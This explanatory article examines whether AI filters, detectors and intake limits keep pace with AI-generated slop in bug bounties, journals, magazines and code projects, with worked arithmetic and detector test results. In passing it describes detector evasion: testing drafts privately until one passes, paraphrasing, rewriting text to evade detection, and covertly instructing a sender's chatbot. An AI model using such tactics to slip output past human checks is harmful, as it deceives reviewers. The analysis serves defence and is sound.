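# Is AI-assisted filtering keeping up with AI-generated low-quality output?

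## What is being filtered, and what keeping up would mean

AI slop is the everyday name for low-quality material that people produce in large quantities with generative AI, systems that create text, code, images, video and sound on request. It reaches anyone who takes contributions from the public, including software projects, scientific journals, magazines, online shops and music services. Many of them now use AI to find and discard the bad items.

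One such item reached curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, in May 2025. Curl's developers estimate that it has some thirty billion installations. On HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws, the user evilginx (2025) claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* that a hostile server could corrupt curl's memory. The report included everything a careful researcher would supply, such as setup instructions, the malicious server's code, a script to launch the attack, output from a debugger (a tool that shows a program's inner state as it runs or crashes), and a rule for detecting the attack on a network. But the function in which the crash supposedly happened did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) quotes Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, admitting that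 he "wasted far too much time" on the report.

A language model can write such a text in seconds from a short request, but refuting it is slow. Someone has to search the source code for the function, and its absence doesn't quite settle the question, because honest reporters also get names wrong. They then have to build the server, run the attack and check that it doesn't crash. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that a report usually occupies three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. That is between one and a half and twelve hours of skilled work per report, in a team of seven where some members may have three hours a week to give.

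Bad vulnerability reports were common before chatbots. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022), Stenberg counted 129 reports over two years, of which 17 described real vulnerabilities, but he could dismiss most of the rest fairly quickly. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the load was bearable because a plausible contribution used to require knowledge of the project and sustained effort, which limited how many people submitted. Generative AI weakened that requirement, but checking a contribution still takes as much work as before.

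### Low quality and AI origin

Dictionaries differ on whether slop has to be made by AI. The Cambridge Dictionary's entry covers very poor online content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", so a human can make it too (quoted in Li and Banks, *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, 2026). Merriam-Webster, which chose slop as its 2025 word of the year, defines it as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says*, 2025). In *Why Slop Matters* (2026), Kommers, Duede and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a strict boundary. They instead list three typical features, all present in the fake curl report: a look of competence with little substance behind it, far less effort than the same thing would take without AI, and suitability for mass production.

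For the purpose of filtering, low-quality output, or slop, is AI-generated material that takes its recipient more effort to assess than it is worth. Being AI-generated does not by itself make something slop, as curl again shows. Stenberg (2026), in *Ignore the Slop*, wrote that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring, while the project was receiving hundreds of mostly accurate reports that people had prepared with AI. He refuses to call these slop. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, partly disagree. The reports often run to hundreds of repetitive lines, and in their view the padding is slop even where the finding is sound, because it adds reading without helping anyone judge the claim. Both positions fit the definition, since a real flaw is usually worth the effort of reading about it, but the padding adds effort without adding value.

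Judgements about whether prose is slop are unreliable. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors judge whether each of 45 news articles and 10 short answers was slop. The three pairs of editors had Cohen's kappa scores of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa understates agreement when one label is much rarer than the other, but a second statistic that allows for this was no higher than 0.21. The editors tended to highlight the same troublesome passages but disagreed over whether those passages made the text slop. A vulnerability report, by contrast, can be checked by testing whether the reported crash happens.

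### Where the material arrives, and what a filter can go by

In open-source software, an outsider proposes a code change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer, who has the right to accept changes, reviews it and merges or rejects it. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting real security flaws (curl's paid $500 to $10,000). The people who run it first triage incoming reports, sorting them into invalid, duplicate, minor and urgent. In peer review, a journal or conference either rejects a paper immediately (desk rejection) or sends it to several researchers in the field, usually unpaid, who advise on whether to publish it. On large platforms, almost anyone can post, and automated systems backed by human moderators remove, label or demote posts that break the rules, often after the public has seen them.

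Platforms differ from the other cases because their users may like what they get. Li and Banks describe an AI-made video, with 186.5 million views, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one. Kommers and colleagues argue that much slop meets a demand that human makers cannot afford to serve. Platform policies therefore vary. Pinterest gives users tools to filter out AI images, whereas a Facebook vice-president has said that the company treats slop the same as human-made content.

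A filter in any channel can judge an item by its origin, quality or sender. An origin detector estimates whether AI made a text, sound or image. In May 2025 a good one would have helped curl, which had yet to see one valid security report "done with AI help", according to a statement by Stenberg reproduced in Willison (2025). Seventeen months later, even a perfectly accurate detector would have been useless to curl, because every recent report involved AI and would have been flagged.

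A quality judge is an AI system that estimates whether a submission is correct or worth attention, regardless of whether a person or an AI made it. This is closer to what the recipient wants to know, but somebody must check the judge. Baltes and colleagues point out that AI comments on a code change add work whenever verifying them takes longer than reviewing the change unaided, and that an AI reviewer may repeat the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code.

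Sender checks ignore the content and judge the submitter, for instance by account age or past accepted work. They take little effort to run. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, but Stenberg found this a weak deterrent to newcomers, who "can just create a new account next week". Requiring a track record before anyone may submit would stop such people, but it would also stop every honest beginner.

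Unlike all of these, an intake limit restricts how much people may submit, or who may submit at all, without judging any item. GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, announced one in June 2026. A project can set how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and anyone at the maximum has to close one, or see it merged, before opening another (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Maintainers can exempt people they trust, which adds a sender check to the limit. GitHub plans to grant exemptions automatically, based on signals such as an earlier merged contribution (*How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*).

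### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose that 100 reports arrive, 20 of them bad, and that a filter flags 24. The numbers here are invented.

| | Bad reports | Good reports | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Let through | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 8 good reports among the flagged ones are false positives, and the 4 bad reports that slip past are misses. The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are bad, here 20%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad, here 16 of 24, or two thirds. The filter wrongly flags only a tenth of the good reports, but a third of its flags are wrong. A vendor can truthfully advertise the smaller figure. Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 5 reports in 100 were bad and the filter kept the same error rates, it would flag 4 bad reports and 9 or 10 good ones, so most of its flags would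 be wrong.

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in their titles or labels. They found 1,959, checked them by hand and threw out 173, in some cases because the word meant something else in that project. The search therefore had a precision of 91.17%. The number of misses is unknown, because the search could not find worthless pull requests that maintainers closed without using one of those words.

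### Five measures

No single accuracy figure can settle whether a defence is keeping up, because the volume, the senders and the recipients' free hours all change. Five measures, read together, come closer:

- Bad items that get through. People learn of these only when somebody notices one later, so any count is a minimum.
- Good items wrongly blocked. These are harder still to count, because a rejected sender may simply leave. Baltes and colleagues want projects that use AI assistance to record the useful contributions it wrongly rejects.
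- Human minutes per item, including the minutes people spend checking the filter's own verdicts. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, cites an example from the security vendor Contrast Security: an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and half an hour of an engineer's time on each came to $128,000, before anyone had fixed anything.
- The size of the backlog. It grows whenever items arrive faster than people and filters settle them, so it depends on review capacity, the human hours available for whatever the filters leave undecided. In Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) the worry is exactly this, with more than one report a day coming in and a list of possible security holes that takes a mental toll simply by existing.
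- Whether the channel stays open to strangers, meaning people with no track record. Since February 2026, as Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) recounts, GitHub has let projects switch off pull requests altogether or reserve them for existing collaborators.

The last of these is needed to interpret the others, because a project that admits nobody has no slop or backlog and spends no time on review. Afroz and colleagues warn that such a project has also cut itself off from the newcomers who would have become its next maintainers. A defence keeps up if none of the five measures gets worse as arrivals grow. Few defences fully meet that standard. More often, recipients improve one measure and let another get worse, and their choice depends on what the channel is for.

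### Spam, and a magazine that closed its doors

E-mail had this problem first. Once businesses could use the internet, in the mid-1990s, a sender could reach thousands of people for almost nothing, and the recipients had to sort the messages. By 2014 spam made up an estimated 90% of e-mail traffic. Laws and lawsuits did little to stop it. Filters did more, and from 2002 programmers were building statistical ones that learned from a user's own sorted mail which words were associated with junk. At least one set aside messages it could not classify for a person to check. Slop is harder to filter than spam because a language model can write every submission differently, whereas bulk mail repeats itself. Magazines and bug bounties also exist to receive submissions from strangers, so they can't do without them the way most people can do without strangers' e-mail.

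Clarkesworld, a science fiction and fantasy magazine, began receiving large numbers of machine-written stories within months of ChatGPT's release. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had long banned people who submitted plagiarised stories. According to Fast Company Middle East, there were fewer than 25 bans a month before October 2022, 50 that December and nearly 120 in January 2023. In February they passed 500, at a magazine that normally received about 1,100 submissions a month, as Quartz reported. On 15 February Clarke wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023), preserved by the AI Incident Database, that 38% of the month's submissions had ended in a ban. By noon on 20 February the month's total was 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023). More than 50 submissions had arrived that morning, and Clarke closed the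 magazine to new work. He told Kotaku he could either "play whack-a-mole all day" or get on with the real submissions.

Clarke could not keep up with the growing number of fakes, although he described rejecting and banning them as simple. He was sure that a few had got past him, and he kept his methods to himself so as not to teach the senders. He had looked at commercial detectors and found them expensive for a short-fiction magazine and prone both to missing fakes and to flagging human writing. One company sold both a detector and a tool for evading detection. He thought other editors might turn to short submission windows, to authors they already knew, or to blocking whole regions from which many fakes came. He expected this to create more barriers "for new and international authors", whom he said short fiction needed.

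## Theory: costs, base rates and adaptation

Neil Clarke could recognise most of the machine-written stories submitted to Clarkesworld, but there were so many that he had to stop taking submissions for a time. Simple arithmetic and a few models from economics and statistics explain how filtering can fall behind without becoming less accurate.

### Volume alone

If an inbox receives 800 good items and 200 bad ones a month, a filter that misses 5% of the bad items lets ten through. If senders then take up AI and the bad items rise to 3,200 while the good ones stay at 800, a filter that still misses 5% lets 160 through. To get back to ten, the miss rate would have to fall to about 0.3%, a sixteenth of what it was, because there are sixteen times as many bad items.

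The effect of the 160 slop items that pass the filter depends on whether people check its output. If they read everything that passes, and the filter wrongly blocks nothing, they read 960 items instead of 810. That is an increase of less than a fifth, although total arrivals have quadrupled, and most recipients would be glad of such a filter. If nobody checks the items after the filter, as with most posts on a large platform, the public sees sixteen times as much slop.

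Accepted slop can also drive away honest senders. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model a journal whose acceptances are valuable to authors only to the extent that readers trust them. They define an acceptance's credibility as the share of genuine work in what the journal endorses. In the example above, if the filter's verdict were final, that share would fall from 800 in 810 (98.8%) to 800 in 960 (83.3%). An acceptance then helps an author's career less, so some honest authors stop submitting, which lowers the share again. In the model, genuine submissions fall abruptly to zero above a certain load of accepted junk. The model doesn't determine where that threshold lies for any actual journal.

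### Precision when bad items are rare

False positives come from the good items, and the flood leaves those unchanged. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-positive rate (the share of good items that the filter wrongly flags), the formula for precision is:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The numerator counts the bad items the filter catches, and the denominator is that number plus the good items it flags by mistake. The table applies the formula to a filter that misses 5% of bad items and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

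| Bad items per 100,000 arrivals | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 76,000 | 200 | 99.7% |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 800 | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49.0% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

The first row describes an inbox with 3,200 bad items and 800 good ones. Its owner could truthfully report that precision had risen from 96.0% to 99.7% since bad items began to surge, even though the number getting through had risen from 10 to 160.

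A filter that works well during a flood of bad reports can be wrong in most of its flags after the flood ends. This could easily have happened at curl in 2026, once invented reports had nearly vanished from its inbox. Making the filter more sensitive would hardly help. At a base rate of 1%, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 50% even if it caught every bad item. To reach 90% precision, it would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.1%.

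### The sender's side

The analysis so far has taken submissions as given, but in practice senders decide whether to submit. A sender has reason to do so as long as the chance of success (p) times the payoff (V) exceeds the cost of trying (c), or p × V > c. Bichler and Gopal apply the same rule to people who produce junk papers, except that the payoff is whatever the author gains by reaching a human reviewer.

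Suppose someone submits reports for a $1,000 bounty and one in ten succeeds. Each report earns $100 on average and takes $50 worth of time to write, so the sender gets back $2 for every dollar spent. The project then installs a filter that cuts the success rate twentyfold, to 0.5%. A report now earns $5 on average, which would not be worth the old cost of writing it. But AI has meanwhile cut that cost a hundredfold, to 50 cents, so the sender gets back $10 for every dollar spent. The filter would have to cut the success rate by another factor of ten to deter this sender.

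Other senders have higher costs or expect smaller gains, and the filter will deter some of them. Bichler and Gopal point out that a filter therefore works in two ways, by catching bad items and by discouraging people from sending them. Suppose a filter facing 3,200 bad items improves its catch rate by one percentage point. If nobody reacts, 32 fewer bad items get through. If a 1% drop in the chance of passing also cuts submissions by 1%, the reduction is twice as large. Bichler and Gopal suggest that this response may be larger among people who mass-produce valid but trivial papers than among people who fabricate results, whose main worries are legal and reputational.

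A rejected sender can also try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Assuming independence is generous to the sender, because a deterministic filter would reject an identical text all 20 times. But a language model can write 20 different texts for little more money. Limiting each sender to three attempts lowers the probability to 14%, if senders can't open other accounts.

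Senders with access to the filter, or to a commercial detector much like it, can test drafts privately and submit only the first one that passes. At a 5% miss rate this takes 20 drafts on average, and the submitted draft is almost certain to get through. If a tenth of the 3,200 bad items came from such senders, all 320 would pass, along with 144 of the rest, so a filter that missed 5% in the laboratory would miss 14.5% overall. A cap on submissions doesn't limit private drafts, which is one reason Clarke keeps his methods secret. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, likewise concludes that fixed tests can overestimate AI reviewers' reliability once authors can query those reviewers and adapt.

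### The receiver's queue

A backlog grows whenever the number of items arriving, multiplied by the human hours each one takes, exceeds the hours reviewers have. Suppose a volunteer project has 60 hours a month for security reports and each report takes three hours in total. The project can settle 20 reports a month. If 30 arrive each month, the backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 after a year.

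The backlog would grow just as fast if all 30 reports were accurate, and probably faster, because real findings need more work than invented ones. Stenberg told a meeting in October 2026 that curl's reports take hours to days each, that the better ones take longer, and that they rarely come with a fix. If the example project's reports were all accurate and took six hours each, it could settle only ten a month, and the backlog would grow by 20 a month even with a perfect slop filter.

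Delays grow well before arrivals reach review capacity. Bichler and Gopal treat human review as a single queue in which the expected time in review is 1/(capacity − arrivals). If a project can settle 20 reports a month, a report spends an average of about three days in review when ten arrive each month, 15 days when 18 arrive and a month when 19 arrive. They describe the formula as a convenient approximation of congestion, not a literal picture of an editorial office. But delays in any queue with irregular arrivals rise steeply near capacity, so recipients can seem to be coping and then suddenly fall behind.

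AI can raise capacity by doing part of the checking. If it halved the time per report, the same project could settle 40 a month, and with 30 arriving, each would again take three days. But if arrivals rose to 39, the wait would be back to a month. Bichler and Gopal derive the general condition that AI checks shorten review only when they save more hours than new submissions add. The checks may be unable to remove those new submissions. A tool that looks for errors will pass a paper that is correct but unimportant, and somebody then has to judge its importance. Curl has had a similar problem with AI-assisted reports of genuine bugs that don't affect security.

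Stenberg's example of the imbalance is a $315 scan that left $128,000 of triage. It comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, which assumes that an engineer costs about $72 an hour and spends half an hour on each finding. The company therefore paid about nine cents for each of its 3,560 findings and would pay $36 to have a person judge one. One company would bear both costs here, but in a bug bounty the sender pays the nine cents and the project provides the half hour. At nine cents a submission, ignoring the sender's own time, a $1,000 bounty makes submitting worthwhile if the chance of winning it is at least about one in 11,000.

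This figure comes from Contrast Security, which sells tools that watch software while it runs, and its article recommends that approach over scanning alone. The half hour is an assumption, and the total assumes that somebody would read every finding, though the company admits many don't deserve it. The program had also been tested for years, so the easy flaws were gone. Still, the company's other tests suggest the result is less likely to be a quirk of one cheap tool. It estimated that a more careful scan, with specialised AI agents tracing how data moves through the program, would cost between $43,000 and $107,000 to run and between $65,000 and $150,000 once people had checked the results. The total is about the same, but whoever runs the scan would pay most of it instead of the reader. If the only reports worth sending cost that much to make, strangers would send far fewer of them.

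Contrast Security also tried using more AI to reduce the reading. It had a panel of three models vote on each of 523 findings. The panel confirmed 14.9% as real and marked 57% as needing further analysis, so people still had to look at about 72% of the findings. When engineers checked the confirmed ones, half were false.

Review capacity isn't fixed either, because reviewers can leave. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models a journal editor who can't see how good a paper is but can see how ambitious it is. Ambition used to be a useful sign of quality because weaker researchers found it hard to imitate. As AI makes it easier, the editor has to require ever larger projects to distinguish strong researchers from weak ones, and these projects take longer to review. Eventually the editor stops trying to distinguish some of the researchers. Reviewers then spend more of their time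 on weak work, see less result from their effort, and volunteer less. Past a certain point in the model, making research easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge and can reduce it, even when the editor makes the best possible decisions.

The result depends on the editor having poor information about quality. If the editor in Achim's model can observe quality directly, lower production costs never reduce reviewing or verified knowledge and can increase both. Better information from a first screening, which a reliable quality judge might supply, also increases the knowledge that reviewers can verify. Achim also describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which encourages more people to take a chance on submitting. Evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is harder to link to AI. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals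 in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, years before ChatGPT was released.

### How well can anyone detect AI text?

There is a mathematical limit on how well any detector can distinguish AI text from human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit from total variation distance (TV), which measures how differently two sources write. For any set of texts, such as all those that open with a question, there is a gap between the probability that an AI's text falls in the set and the probability that a human's does. TV is the largest such gap across all possible sets. It is 0 if the two sources write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text.

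For any detector judging one text, the share of AI texts it catches can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. Put another way, its miss rate and its false-positive rate must add up to at least 1 − TV, so a detector that has reached this limit can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Sadasivan and colleagues turn this into a ceiling on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1:

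AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.68. Their more practical example is a plagiarism checker that should catch 90% of AI texts while accusing fewer than 1% of human writers, which requires a TV of at least 0.89. For the flooded inbox, holding misses to 0.3% and false positives to 1% requires a TV of about 0.987, meaning that AI and human writing must hardly overlap.

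The inequality is sound, but the pessimism that people draw from it also assumes that better models write more like humans. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with two small experiments. In one, larger neural networks imitated an artificial language of three-word sequences more closely. In the other, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the kind of web pages it had learned from. They sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups so that they could estimate the distance between the two kinds of text, and it shrank as the models grew. Both experiments tested systems trained only to imitate. Developers also train today's chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, which can give them a recognisable manner that greater capability does not remove. However, a determined sender can train or instruct a model to write like a particular group of people,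 and the bound then applies to that narrower comparison.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but object that it applies to a single sample. With more independent samples from the same source, small differences add up and the effective TV approaches 1. The number of samples a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the distance between AI and human writing quadruples the text required, but a finite amount is always enough unless the two are identical. In their tests, a simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared had an AUROC of 73% on single passages and 97% on pairs. Longer passages also helped, even after the researchers ran the AI text through a paraphrasing program, although paraphrasing reduced detection by about 15%.

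Whether a recipient can use this depends on how much text arrives from one source. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a social media account with hundreds of posts. A journal gets one long manuscript, which helps less than its length suggests because its sentences depend on one another, and their theorem requires more text when that is the case. The manuscript may also be partly written by a person, in which case there is no yes-or-no answer to whether AI wrote it. A bug bounty program gets a page or two from a new account. Real detectors also perform below the theoretical limit, because reaching it would require knowing exactly how probable each text is under both human and AI authorship.

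### Does growth favour the attacker?

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, equal growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They wrote about invasions and cyberattacks, so their findings apply to slop only by analogy.

Their cyber model has a program with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and repairs D, so the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N that still work. Suppose N is 10 and both sides make the same effort. If each finds one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. That rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and to zero at ten, when the defender has found them all. They call the rising phase gap exploitation and the falling phase defensive saturation. The falling phase occurs only if the defender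 can cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point is enough to protect it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missile defence would probably fail to meet the first of these conditions. If every interceptor has the same chance of missing, and the defender launches a fixed number of interceptors per missile, the number of missiles that get through rises in proportion to the number fired, as in the inbox example. With one interceptor per missile and a 5% chance of missing, 10 out of 200 missiles get through, and 160 out of 3,200.

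Whether defenders can exhaust a flood of reports depends on what the reports contain. A program has a finite number of real flaws, so finding them eventually exhausts the supply if developers add new ones more slowly than they are found. Stenberg expects curl's wave of accurate reports to slow down at some point for roughly this reason. Invented flaws have no such limit, and neither do mediocre papers, songs or product reviews, so defenders can't use up the supply by dealing with them.

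Under the missile formula, one remedy is to fire twice, which here means using two filters. Two independent filters that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%, letting through only 8 of the 3,200 bad items. AI checks are cheap enough to make this attractive. But false positives would increase because an item must pass both filters, and two that each wrongly flag 1% of good items would block nearly 2%. Independence is harder to achieve, because AI systems that learned from similar data tend to be fooled by similar things. Baltes and colleagues raise the same concern about AI reviewers of AI-written code.

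### Reviewer time as a commons

The sender's rule, p × V > c, includes only the sender's own costs, not the reviewer's half hour. Economists call a cost that falls on somebody else an externality, and Baltes and colleagues argue that in software it has produced a tragedy of the commons. The phrase comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 example of a shared pasture, where each herder gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so all of them add cows until the pasture fails. In software, the shared resources are reviewers' time and expertise, along with the quality of shared code and public documentation. The researchers came across one team in which six reviewers faced 30 pull requests a day. They add that better AI doesn't remove the problem by itself, because total review time still grows with the number of contributions as long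 as a person has to check any part of each one.

Baltes and colleagues base their evidence for the mechanism on 1,154 posts in 15 online discussions where developers used the phrase "AI slop". People who use that phrase are mostly complaining, so the posts show how the burden arises but can't establish how common it is. The researchers' main interest is in solutions, and they draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had sustained fisheries, forests and pastures for generations under rules they made themselves, with clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that began mildly. Baltes and colleagues propose that projects state what evidence a contribution must include before anyone reviews it, tighten the requirement when reviewers are short of time, and return incomplete work before moving to stronger sanctions, such as limiting a repeat offender's open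 pull requests.

The analogy with Ostrom's communities is weakest when contributors are strangers with no lasting stake in a project. Her herders and fishers knew one another and would need the same resource next year. Someone who submits an AI-written change to fifty projects to pad a CV won't need any of them again, and has little reason to care what the rules are or to help enforce them. The proposals suit regular contributors and colleagues inside a company much better. With strangers, projects would have to rely mostly on automatic checks.

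### What defenders have on their side

A recipient can compare everything that arrives, while a sender sees only a few verdicts. A hundred reports that look unremarkable individually may share a structure or an invented function name. By the reasoning of Chakraborty and colleagues, recipients who pool their data also have more text per source, so they can sooner detect an account that sends one item to each of thirty projects. This works only if someone can link the items, which is difficult when a sender uses a new account and a different style each time.

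Software projects have a better advantage because they can run the code they receive. A bug report can include a test that triggers the bug, and a proposed fix can include one that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Baltes and colleagues recommend that repository tools run such tests automatically, and that they check the tests by planting errors in the code to see whether the tests fail. A machine does this in seconds, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. The limit on origin detection doesn't apply either, since a test can't trigger a nonexistent crash, however human the report sounds. But running code shows only what the program does. A person still has to judge whether a bug matters for security or a change belongs in the project, and short stories and songs can't be tested this way.

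Finally, a recipient can raise c. An intake limit does this without a fee, because a person who may submit only three papers a year uses up one of those chances by submitting a weak paper. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) makes this argument and notes that the limit works without the journal judging quality or detecting AI, provided that authors know which of their own papers are better. A fee raises c directly. The bounty hunter's reports in the earlier example are worth $5 each after the filter, so a $6 fee makes them a losing bet, while an honest researcher with a 30% chance at the same $1,000 would still expect to come out far ahead. In a simplified version of Achim's model with two types of researcher, fees that vary with a paper's ambition can fully undo the damage once production costs are low enough.

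A user who reports a flaw in a free program out of goodwill expects almost no payoff, so V is close to zero. A small fee or a long form may be enough to make that person give up.

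## Laboratory tests of AI-text detectors

The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived applies to the best possible detector. Researchers test actual products on texts whose origin they already know. In these tests, the leading commercial detectors now catch almost everything a chatbot writes in response to a simple request, and they very rarely flag text written before ChatGPT's release. They do worse on human writing that AI has edited and on AI text that someone has rewritten to avoid detection.

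### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among the likelier ones. To examine a text, the detector runs it through a language model and records the probability, p, of each word given the words before it. A common summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

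If every word in a text had a probability of one in twenty, the text's perplexity would be 20. Chatbots favour likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. But some people write predictably, and an odd request can make a chatbot's answer look unpredictable.

Two refinements are meant to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text's words with others that a language model might have put in the same places. It takes the log-probability of the actual text, subtracts the average for the alternatives and divides by their standard deviation. A high score suggests that AI wrote the text. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity under one model by the perplexity that a related model's predictions would have. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low for AI text. Neither method needs training examples, but both work best when the AI that wrote the text resembles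 the model that scores it. Two of the studies below scored texts with Falcon-7B, a small model from 2023.

Most commercial products are instead classifiers, neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they built Pangram, which their company, Pangram Labs, sells. For each human text, they have a language model write a closely matching "synthetic mirror", so that the network learns differences in the writing rather than in subject matter. They then look for human texts that the network wrongly flags, generate mirrors of those, and train it again. The company repeats the cycle until it finds no more errors, and adds text from new AI models as they come out. Since version 3.0, the detector also estimates how heavily AI has edited a text.

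A watermark requires the cooperation of whoever runs the AI. In one well-known scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves anew at each word, and the generator slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the words from the favoured halves. A human writer would choose such words about half the time, so the probability of 130 or more in 200 by chance is less than one in 50,000. The false-positive rate can therefore be calculated without a sample of human texts. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Anthropic's Claude now watermarks its text. But recipients get submissions from many AI models, and watermarks identify only text from models whose developers add them, unless the recipient can covertly pass instructions to the sender's chatbot, as the ICML conference did in 2026.

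### Plain AI text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. With each detector's threshold set at 0.5, an open-source classifier trained on GPT-2 output wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages, while Pangram flagged none, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Depending on the AI model, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, GPTZero between 0.3% and 2.9%, and Originality.ai between 2.7% and 37%.

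On those figures, GPTZero missed fewer AI passages than Pangram for three of the four models. Jabarian and Imas still rank Pangram well ahead because it performs better under a strict "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate the recipient will accept. The recipient adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of AI passages, while GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero had apparently given its top score to 0.7% of the human passages, so it could stay under the cap only by flagging nothing. It was useful again with a cap of 1%.

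A detector with a measured false-positive rate of zero may still flag some human writing as AI-generated. As a rule of thumb, no errors in *n* trials suggests a true rate below 3/*n*, which is 0.15% here. At that rate, more than 100 of 75,000 human texts could be wrongly flagged. Jabarian and Imas also set the caps using the same passages on which they measured performance, which inflates every detector's results. Larger checks are reassuring, though. In *IdeaLens* (2026), Pangram 4, released that year, flagged none of 10,000 web pages from April 2019. The company itself reports one false positive per 24,000 human documents and says it catches 99.66% of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026).

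The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 human passages by 99 well-known authors and on passages by three newer AI models. When the models had only a basic prompt, each detector missed at most two of 297 passages. When the models were imitating a particular author, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with miss rates of 24% to 29%. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, and counting it as a catch would cut Pangram's overall miss rate to 6%. The fake curl report and the typical junk paper are in technical prose, so the scientific figures are probably more relevant to them.

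### Reviews that AI has only polished

Many conferences and journals let reviewers improve their English with AI but not delegate the review to it. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could enforce such a rule. They started with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers, all from 2017 or earlier. Language models wrote new reviews from the paper and the conference's guidelines, sometimes with general advice on reviewing. The models also expanded key points from human reviews into full reviews, and polished human reviews for grammar and clarity with instructions to keep the content. The researchers discarded any polished review that had grown by more than a quarter. The final collection had 50,156 reviews, including 2,000 that the researchers rewrote to evade detection.

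The table gives the percentage of texts that each detector labeled AI in the harder part of the collection, for which five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to varied prompts. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed", which the researchers did not count as AI. For the other three detectors, they chose thresholds at which the detectors flagged none of a separate set of older human-written reviews.

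| Detector | AI, from the paper | AI, with reviewing advice | AI, from human notes | Human, AI-polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Log-likelihood | 46.0 | 40.9 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

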